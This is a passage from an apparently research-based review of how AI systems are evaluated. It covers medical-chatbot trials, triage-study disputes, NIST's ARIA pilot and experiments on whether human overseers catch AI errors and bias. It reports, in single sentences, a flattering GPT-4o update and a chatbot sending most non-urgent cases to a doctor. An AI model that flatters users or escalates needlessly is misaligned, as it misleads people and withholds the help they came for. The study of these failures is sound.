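Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for a human. But in several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right.

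An exam question contains the facts a doctor needs because an examiner has chosen them, whereas a patient has to decide what to mention. The student with the headache may leave out that the pain came on suddenly because it doesn't seem important, and the model may then miss a haemorrhage it would have recognised from the full description.

Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which a second language model played the patient, which might be more realistic than testing a model alone. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their choices also varied less than those of real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

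The simulations also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers found no relationship between simulated and human scores for naming conditions. For the course of action, people scored only 2 or 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. Ten scenarios per model are too few to estimate this precisely, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Even so, the results show that these simulated patients cannot stand in for people.

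### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They say it is unclear whether better models would do better with real users or only widen the gap. Later studies have tested newer models on parts of the problem, but without human participants.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four scripted cases in July 2026 to see what happens when a patient's first message is vague. One case opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient revealed only later that they took insulin, had skipped a dose and were breathing abnormally. These are signs of possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

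In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Hua and colleagues then added a short general instruction to ask questions first, check for risky plans and end with a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice. The models had already corrected the patient's unsafe plans, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 instances, and with the instruction they did so in all 9.

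The newer models still tended to advise too early, but whoever deploys them can change this with an instruction, without retraining. However, the instruction did not reliably get the models to ask for the decisive facts, and each combination ran only once. Early advice can also be safe if it comes with clear warnings about when to seek help.

*PSEBench* (2026) found similar unevenness in a different task, sorting reports of patient-safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both classified reports accurately, but GPT-5 almost never escalated the ambiguous ones, a difference that an overall accuracy score would not show.

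### A disputed test of ChatGPT Health

The Oxford trial suggests that artificial tests make models look safer than they are in use. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, suggests that such tests may also make models look more dangerous.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

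ChatGPT Health was told to use only the information in the message, ask no questions, and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to an emergency department immediately). According to DHInsights (2026), it sometimes described the danger correctly in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It also sent about 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, so it was sometimes too cautious as well.

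*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the released data. The headline figure comes from just four of the 60 descriptions, the only ones for which D was the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. Each had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 were too low, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. The figure therefore mostly reflects the two asthma cases and provides very little evidence about emergencies in general.

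Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 descriptions through six other leading models. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's own style, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models converted the written answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
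|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The more natural format produced the worst result on emergencies, the opposite of what one would expect if the exam format had created the danger. But every written answer counted as under-triage had received a C, which means the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get care the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The conditional part is lost when a judge has to reduce such a plan to one letter.

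The answer format can also change the result in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers but in none of the 25 answers given as a letter choice. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed the errors to the format rather than the models' ability. They narrowed that claim after the second experiment because a model may really give different advice when asked for a different kind of answer.

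Their results are good evidence against quoting 52 per cent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, because the researchers did not test it. The researchers used only the plain version of each case, and point out that ChatGPT Health got three of the four plain emergency cases right. That comparison favours ChatGPT Health, because on the asthma case described only by its symptoms, it chose C in 15 of the 16 versions, all but the plain one.

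The criticism of the exam format applies less to one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. When friends or family played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. Both sides of the comparison used the same exam rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

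The two sides also disagree about medicine. A doctor working with Fraile Navarro did not accept that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, needed to go to an emergency department. The doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. One doctor's view of a small sample is not conclusive, but some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement between clinicians.

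Neither study let a patient reply, although 37 per cent of the written answers in the second included at least one question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can get answers to its questions and then revise its advice. This would be closer to a consultation, though Bean and colleagues' results suggest that real patients would still respond in ways the testers did not expect.

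### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) had already proposed dividing evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of a system's surroundings than the one before.

The *capability* layer covers what the technology does when tested alone, such as how often it makes factual errors. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens to the people who use it, such as whether they believe those errors. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, such as a general loss of trust in the news.

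A capability test of a medical chatbot checks whether the model recognises meningitis from a full description. An interaction test, such as the Oxford trial, checks whether a person with the symptoms ends up seeking the right care. A systemic evaluation might check whether cautious chatbots are sending so many healthy people to hospital that sick people wait longer. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that their participants had become more cautious, but they recommend watching for this as use grows.

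Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They reviewed the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023 and found that most belonged to the capability layer. Even there, coverage was narrow. The 83 evaluations they counted of how systems represent or demean social groups largely neglected traits such as age, religion and disability. The review shows where researchers had looked by 2023, but not which layer produces the most harm.

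### NIST's three-level pilot

NIST, the US standards agency, tried combining three levels of testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these levels as model testing, red teaming and field testing. Unlike DeepMind's layers, they include no measure of effects on society.

Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A television guide had to avoid revealing plots, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts.

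*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three applications, based on 196 sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its task. The last two rows of the table cover only whether the application broke its rules.

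| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Rule-breaking, model testing | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Rule-breaking, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Model testing made the travel planner and television guide look less risky than field testing did, but it made the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner result may have arisen because users missed problems that annotators spotted, the model performed poorly on automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real use.

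The last explanation is easy to believe because the meal planner's model test used only eight prompts, published in NIST (2025), all from an exchange about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One was a request for them "the more raw, the better". Results from a broader set might have matched the field test more closely, so the pilot is weak evidence against model testing in general.

The overall scores also combine different measures. For example, field testing counted superfluous material in the answers, but model testing did not. On rule-breaking alone, the television guide looked worse in model testing than in the field, the reverse of the overall result. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the applications, because they had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were.

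The pilot shows that an agency can run all three kinds of test on the same application and that the results may differ widely. Nobody counted what went wrong when the applications were in ordinary use, so the pilot does not show which result to trust. NIST also worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to open red teaming to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. A follow-up exercise found 139 new ways to break AI systems, but its results were never made public, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

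### The risks that developers write down

A tester usually needs some idea of what to test for. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers write down with those that researchers discuss and with harms that have already occurred. The developers' risks came from about 460,000 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of 967 entries, and the harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

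Developers concentrated on the model. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 per cent of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations made up 37 per cent. Both kinds of problem do occur, accounting for 27 and 24 per cent of recorded incidents respectively. But malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up only 4 per cent of the risks developers mentioned, compared with 17 per cent of those researchers mentioned and 22 per cent of incidents.

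Researchers gave much more attention to slow, diffuse harms. Social, economic and environmental damage made up 18 per cent of their list but only 4 per cent of incidents. Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions made up 7 per cent of the researchers' list, 2 per cent of incidents and 0.6 per cent of developers' risks.

The incident shares don't match the true distribution of harm, because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a patient who left meningitis off a list. The 2 per cent share for overreliance and loss of control is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

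The developers' shares are also hard to interpret. Only 14 per cent of the model cards had a section on risk, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no substance, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Many of the rest were copies. Rao and colleagues included the duplicates when they compared the three sources, so a paragraph that thousands of developers had pasted from a popular model counted thousands of times. The result describes what model cards contain, which may differ from what developers would say in an interview.

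Still, the gap on malicious use makes sense. One developer listed the risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces". A test of the model can measure how realistic the faces are, but whether anyone loses money to fraud depends on the fraudster, the victim and the bank. Rao and colleagues recommend that risk descriptions at least state the situation in which the harm might occur, which would give field testers a starting point.

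### What each kind of test does best

Model-level tests are best when testers need many repetitions or tight control. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could change the form of an answer while keeping the medical facts the same, and collect hundreds of responses in each format. Developers can also rerun such tests after every update, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends keeping a set of tests for this purpose.

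Automated tests are also better at finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. There is a 55 per cent chance that this never happens in a trial of 600 conversations. An automated test can run 100,000 conversations and should find about 100 cases, but only if those conversations contain whatever triggers the failure. For some dangers, such as help with making weapons, a realistic trial with members of the public would itself be unsafe.

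A bad result from testing a model alone is often more informative than a good one. A model that can't recognise meningitis from a complete description will probably also miss it when a worried person describes only some of the symptoms. After a good result, testers still have to find out what happens when someone doesn't mention a stiff neck.

Payments to participants in field tests and trials can be fairly low. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, or about £3,000 in total. The greater burden was time, including seven doctors' work on the scenarios, the researchers' own work and the delay before publication. They finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal published the results in February 2026, after developers had released much stronger models. A company testing its own product would not have to wait for a journal, but it would still need weeks to recruit people and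 analyse what they did.

Someone also has to judge what happened in each conversation. In one set of ARIA judgements about rule-breaking, annotators found a violation 185 times and could not decide 111 times. Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable method but says it does not scale easily. Automated judges are cheaper but can be inconsistent.

Adding real users doesn't guarantee a useful test either. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update with many users but mainly measured whether they liked it. Bean and colleagues compared participants' choices with correct answers and included a control group without a chatbot. They found that 43 per cent of people using a chatbot chose the right course of action, and the control group let them see that people without one did about as well.

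## Laboratory experiments on whether overseers catch errors and bias

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a right one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 10 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 60 of the model's errors and adds 90 of her own, so the total rises from 100 to 150. Counting only the 40 errors she caught would miss the 90 she added.

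At that catch rate, she helps only if she spoils fewer than 40 of the 900 right outputs, or about 4.4 per cent. More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* the share of right outputs she spoils. She reduces the number of errors when

*f* < *he* / (1 − *e*)

As the model improves, an overseer must spoil a smaller share of its correct outputs if she is to do more good than harm. If only 1 per cent of the outputs are wrong and she corrects 40 per cent of those errors, she has to spoil fewer than 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. An overseer who improved the results of a poor model can therefore make the results of a better one worse, even if she works exactly as before.

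This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error did five times as much harm as a needless override, the model's 100 errors would count as 500 without the overseer. With her, the errors she missed would count as 300 and her needless overrides as 90, for a lower total of 390. At these rates, she reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a needless override.

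Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence she wants before she acts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as

*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the overseer overrides) and *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs she overrides). The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is higher when she is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Her criterion, *c*, is higher when she wants more evidence before overriding an output.

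The overseer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.8. If she became more cautious, she would spoil fewer right outputs, but she could not improve much on the model alone. Under the theory's usual assumptions, with the best criterion for this job, she would override only about nine outputs in 1,000, five of them rightly. That would cut the total from 150 errors to about 98, two fewer than the model makes without her. A larger improvement would require better sensitivity. For example, an overseer who caught 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and spoiled 2 per cent of the right ones would leave 38 errors.

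Experiments suggest that people who work with AI often add about as many errors as they remove. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reports that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform whichever was better alone. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so this average is a poor guide to any particular job.

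### Biased recommendations in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 American adults to shortlist job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

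Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, in random order, they saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked the same kinds of CV. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

| AI's recommendations | Share of AI's recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that participants favoured White candidates |
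|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants almost exactly reproduced the AI's moderate bias, whichever group it favoured, and resisted its severe bias only about one time in ten. Results for low-status jobs were similar. The AI also influenced participants who rated its recommendations as poor. When it severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than they were without it.

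But the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. No single recommendation was wrong, and each offered a convenient way to break a tie. The experiment is strong evidence that a tool's bias can carry over into human reviewers' decisions, but it doesn't show that reviewers would accept a worse candidate because an AI recommended him. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

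For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

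One group of professionals had no AI. A second used a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third used a "generic" model that considered both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

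Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Yet they relied on both models to the same limited extent. Even when a model gave one applicant a grade two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

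Such a weak influence can still matter to a large employer. If a model recommended the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and recruiters followed the recommendation 55 per cent of the time, the firm would hire 550 men and 450 women.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim but gives less support to the second, because people followed the generic model only 55 per cent of the time and so probably discriminated much less than it would have by itself. However, they ignored good advice as well as bad, and did no better financially than the group without AI.

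The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Even the fair model, which had this bias removed from its inputs, did not reduce it in the final decisions.

Wilson's participants copied the AI's preferences closely, while the European professionals mostly decided for themselves. One possible reason is that the European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the AI. The two experiments also differed in time limits, payment and who took part, so comparing them cannot establish why the results differed.

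### A wrong grade with the answer beside it

A shortlist often has no correct answer, so leaving it unchanged is hard to count as a mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a task in which the error was easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so a fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, so a fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI.

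| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh suggestion | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient suggestion | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points when the grade was harsh, or 22 per cent of the error under the human label. They found no significant difference for lenient grades, but on its own that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis, however, found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

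The larger problem was that teachers only partly corrected the suggested grade, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. The suggestion was three points off and the list made the fair grade easy to work out, but teachers' final grades were still an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair grade. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The AI label seems to have made this somewhat worse for harsh grades.

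Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to harsh AI grades because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because teachers answered the questions about competence after grading and, on average, rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The label's effect also seemed larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These differences were uncertain, but the results give no reason to assume that technology enthusiasts make better overseers.

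### A heart-sound classifier that stops working

Real tools can also deteriorate while people are using them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this with 48 participants who classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

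The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. They then made its recommendations correct for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

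On the first ten recordings, participants using the AI were right 81 per cent of the time, nine points less than the AI alone. The AI made only one mistake in those ten, so participants must have replaced between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones, depending on how often they caught the mistake. Their overrides did more harm than good, much like those of the overseer in the opening example.

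For the last ten recordings, every AI recommendation was wrong, and the participants' accuracy fell to 58 per cent, which is also the share of the AI's errors they caught. They did much better than the AI but would have done better still without it. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly as the AI got worse.

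Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. Under the first, the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second from the 11th recording onwards, when the AI was bad. An organisation could easily miss both failures if it applied only whichever standard was easier to meet.

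The experiment compressed a complete breakdown into 40 recordings, whereas a real malfunction might be slower or affect only some patients. Participants also could not examine a patient or look at other test results. Doctors in practice would have more information, though they might be tired or in a hurry.

### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

An AI recommendation can change the kind of errors people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some sets contained misleading words that seemed to fit an absent theme. The task was a harmless stand-in for a forensic analyst deciding whether digital files point to a suspect. A hit meant recognising a theme that was present, and a false alarm meant accepting one that was absent.

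One group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI recommendation that was right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence. Compared with the group without AI, their criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The group with exploration tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

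For example, suppose the criterion of someone with a sensitivity of 1 falls from 1.16, the paper's baseline estimate, to 0.82. Her false alarms would rise from about 5 to 9 per cent, and her hits from about 25 to 37 per cent. If she were looking for fraud, she would catch more fraudsters but accuse nearly twice as many honest people. Her overall accuracy alone might not show this change.

Benk and Miller add that experts were as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task was related to sensitivity but not to the criterion. This goes beyond their evidence, since the participants were members of the public who differed in their skill at word puzzles. A forensic analyst might behave differently, especially if a court regularly challenged her conclusions.

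People with exploration tools and no recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation. An employer who wants reviewers to keep their own standard of evidence may therefore have to accept slower decisions.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to improve oversight, but some studies measured accuracy, others bias, and others how often people followed the AI. A remedy can succeed on one measure and have no effect on the others.

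In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, having people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, which might be expected to reduce anchoring, did not improve diagnostic accuracy overall. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to judge first and let them revise their answers afterwards. For the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, this group ended up with 52 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw the recommendation first.

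Each group had only 24 people, so that gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the result does not support the idea that it helps. The participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96 per cent accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first might still preserve doctors' diagnostic skills, which the experiment did not measure.

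**Explanations.** In Benk and Miller's experiment, adding an explanation to the recommendation did not improve accuracy, and the group that received explanations needed the least evidence before deciding. The reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' studies suggests one reason. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when people found out whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. Feedback may let people learn when an explanation signals a good answer. But this compares different studies, so something else about the ones with feedback could account for the difference. Many workplaces would also struggle to provide feedback, since a recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

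Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart showing how biased the AI was, which group it disadvantaged and which inputs contributed. They asked 48 American adults without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole, using criminal records from the data behind COMPAS. They assigned each record to Black and White candidates of both sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation and some with both the recommendation and the chart.

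Daish and colleagues made up both the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right half the time. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on White candidates. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the average gap that would arise by chance if participants treated both groups identically and were right 60 per cent of the time.

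| | Alone | With AI | With AI and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The racial gap fell by more than half, and the gap between men and women fell by a similar amount. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as they did alone, and chance produces smaller gaps when there are more decisions. One extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points when there are four Black and four White candidates, but by about 6 points when there are 16 of each. In all three conditions, the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

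The calculation above suggests that the different numbers of decisions distorted the results, although Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that this would not happen. The share of parole denials that were correct also seemed to rise, from 45 to 63 per cent. But half of the candidates in each condition reoffended, so anyone who was right 60 per cent of the time overall must have been right in more than half of their denials. The 45 per cent figure probably comes from averaging percentages across people who denied only a few of their eight candidates.

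In this experiment, the chart did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, and their usability ratings for the software fell from 72.8 out of 100 with the AI alone to 65.2 with the chart. The chart may still work, but an experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition would be a much better test.

**Warnings.** The Joint Research Centre warned users of its generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of its fair model that relying on it would not. Professionals still followed the discriminatory generic model as often as the fair one. The warning may have reduced reliance somewhat, but the experiment had no group that used the generic model without a warning for comparison.

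Some participants may have understood the warning and decided to use the model anyway. They earned more if they chose well, and the generic hiring model was 91 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the fair one, although the researchers did not check either model on separate data. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the model, which a warning about bias does not provide.

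People may respond more to bias they discover themselves. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with German and Turkish job candidates in which participants relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias in them. People who notice bias may have been more sceptical to begin with, so pointing it out might not have the same effect.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with AI training received either error-free advice from a language model or advice that contained errors. Their average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because it included no untrained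 physicians for comparison.

Wilson and colleagues had half of their participants take an implicit association test before reading any CVs. The test, common in workplace bias training, is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect two ideas, in this case race and social status. People who took it first were about 13 per cent more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant.

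Even if the effect is real, it is a shift in people's own preferences, which can happen without their noticing what the AI is doing. For high-status jobs, the shift would counteract an AI's bias towards White candidates but add to a bias towards Black candidates. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so an employer could not use the scores to select better overseers.

### Noticing a pattern across cases

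The Greek teachers had to correct one wrong grade, and everything they needed was on the page. Group bias is harder to catch because it may not be visible in any single case. When Wilson's simulated AI recommended two White candidates over two equally qualified Black ones, a participant might reasonably have thought this was a coincidence. The recommendation was discriminatory because the AI would have favored the White candidates every time, but each participant saw only one set of severely biased recommendations.

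Reviewing several cases may not be enough to reveal bias, even if the overseer catches every error. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 20 per cent of qualified women. A recruiter reviews ten qualified applicants of each sex and recognises every wrongful rejection. There is a 38 per cent chance that she will find at least as many among the men as among the women. If she does find more among the women, the difference will often be two against one, which is too small to rule out chance. An analyst with records of 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women would expect about 100 wrongful rejections among the men and 200 among the women, and could be almost certain that the tool was treating the sexes differently.

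The recruiter could correct every wrongful rejection she sees without realising that the tool is biased. The analyst could be sure of the bias, for example by estimating error rates from a sample, without knowing which of the rejected women were qualified. They need different information. The recruiter can reinstate an applicant, while the analyst can have the vendor change the tool.

People also struggle to spot patterns that are much stronger than this one. After the heart-sound experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, even though it had been wrong ten times in a row. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The participants had overridden more than half of its last ten recommendations, which means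 that many were rejecting individual errors without concluding that the tool had become less reliable.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for no one in the second. The physicians could have learned from the evidence that the AI was wrong, but they trusted its classification in both experiments. In the second, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

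Few experiments can show whether overseers do better after months with the same tool or stop paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 studies with randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people, so that researchers could see whether users grow more or less reliant on it and whether they have lost any skill when it is gone.

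Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a failing or biased model, because they can track its results across many patients and compare subgroups. But someone has to do that monitoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an external validation and an audit in which deployed models performed poorly or inequitably and no one noticed while they were in use.

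Participants in the Joint Research Centre's workshops suggested reviewing the overrides as well. If an employer records each recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the reason for it, an analyst can check whether the tool, the recruiters or both treat groups differently. For example, recruiters might reverse 10 per cent of the tool's rejections of men and 5 per cent of its rejections of women. The analyst would then need to find out whether the tool had made more mistakes about the men or the recruiters had been more willing to reconsider them.

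## Field studies of human oversight at work

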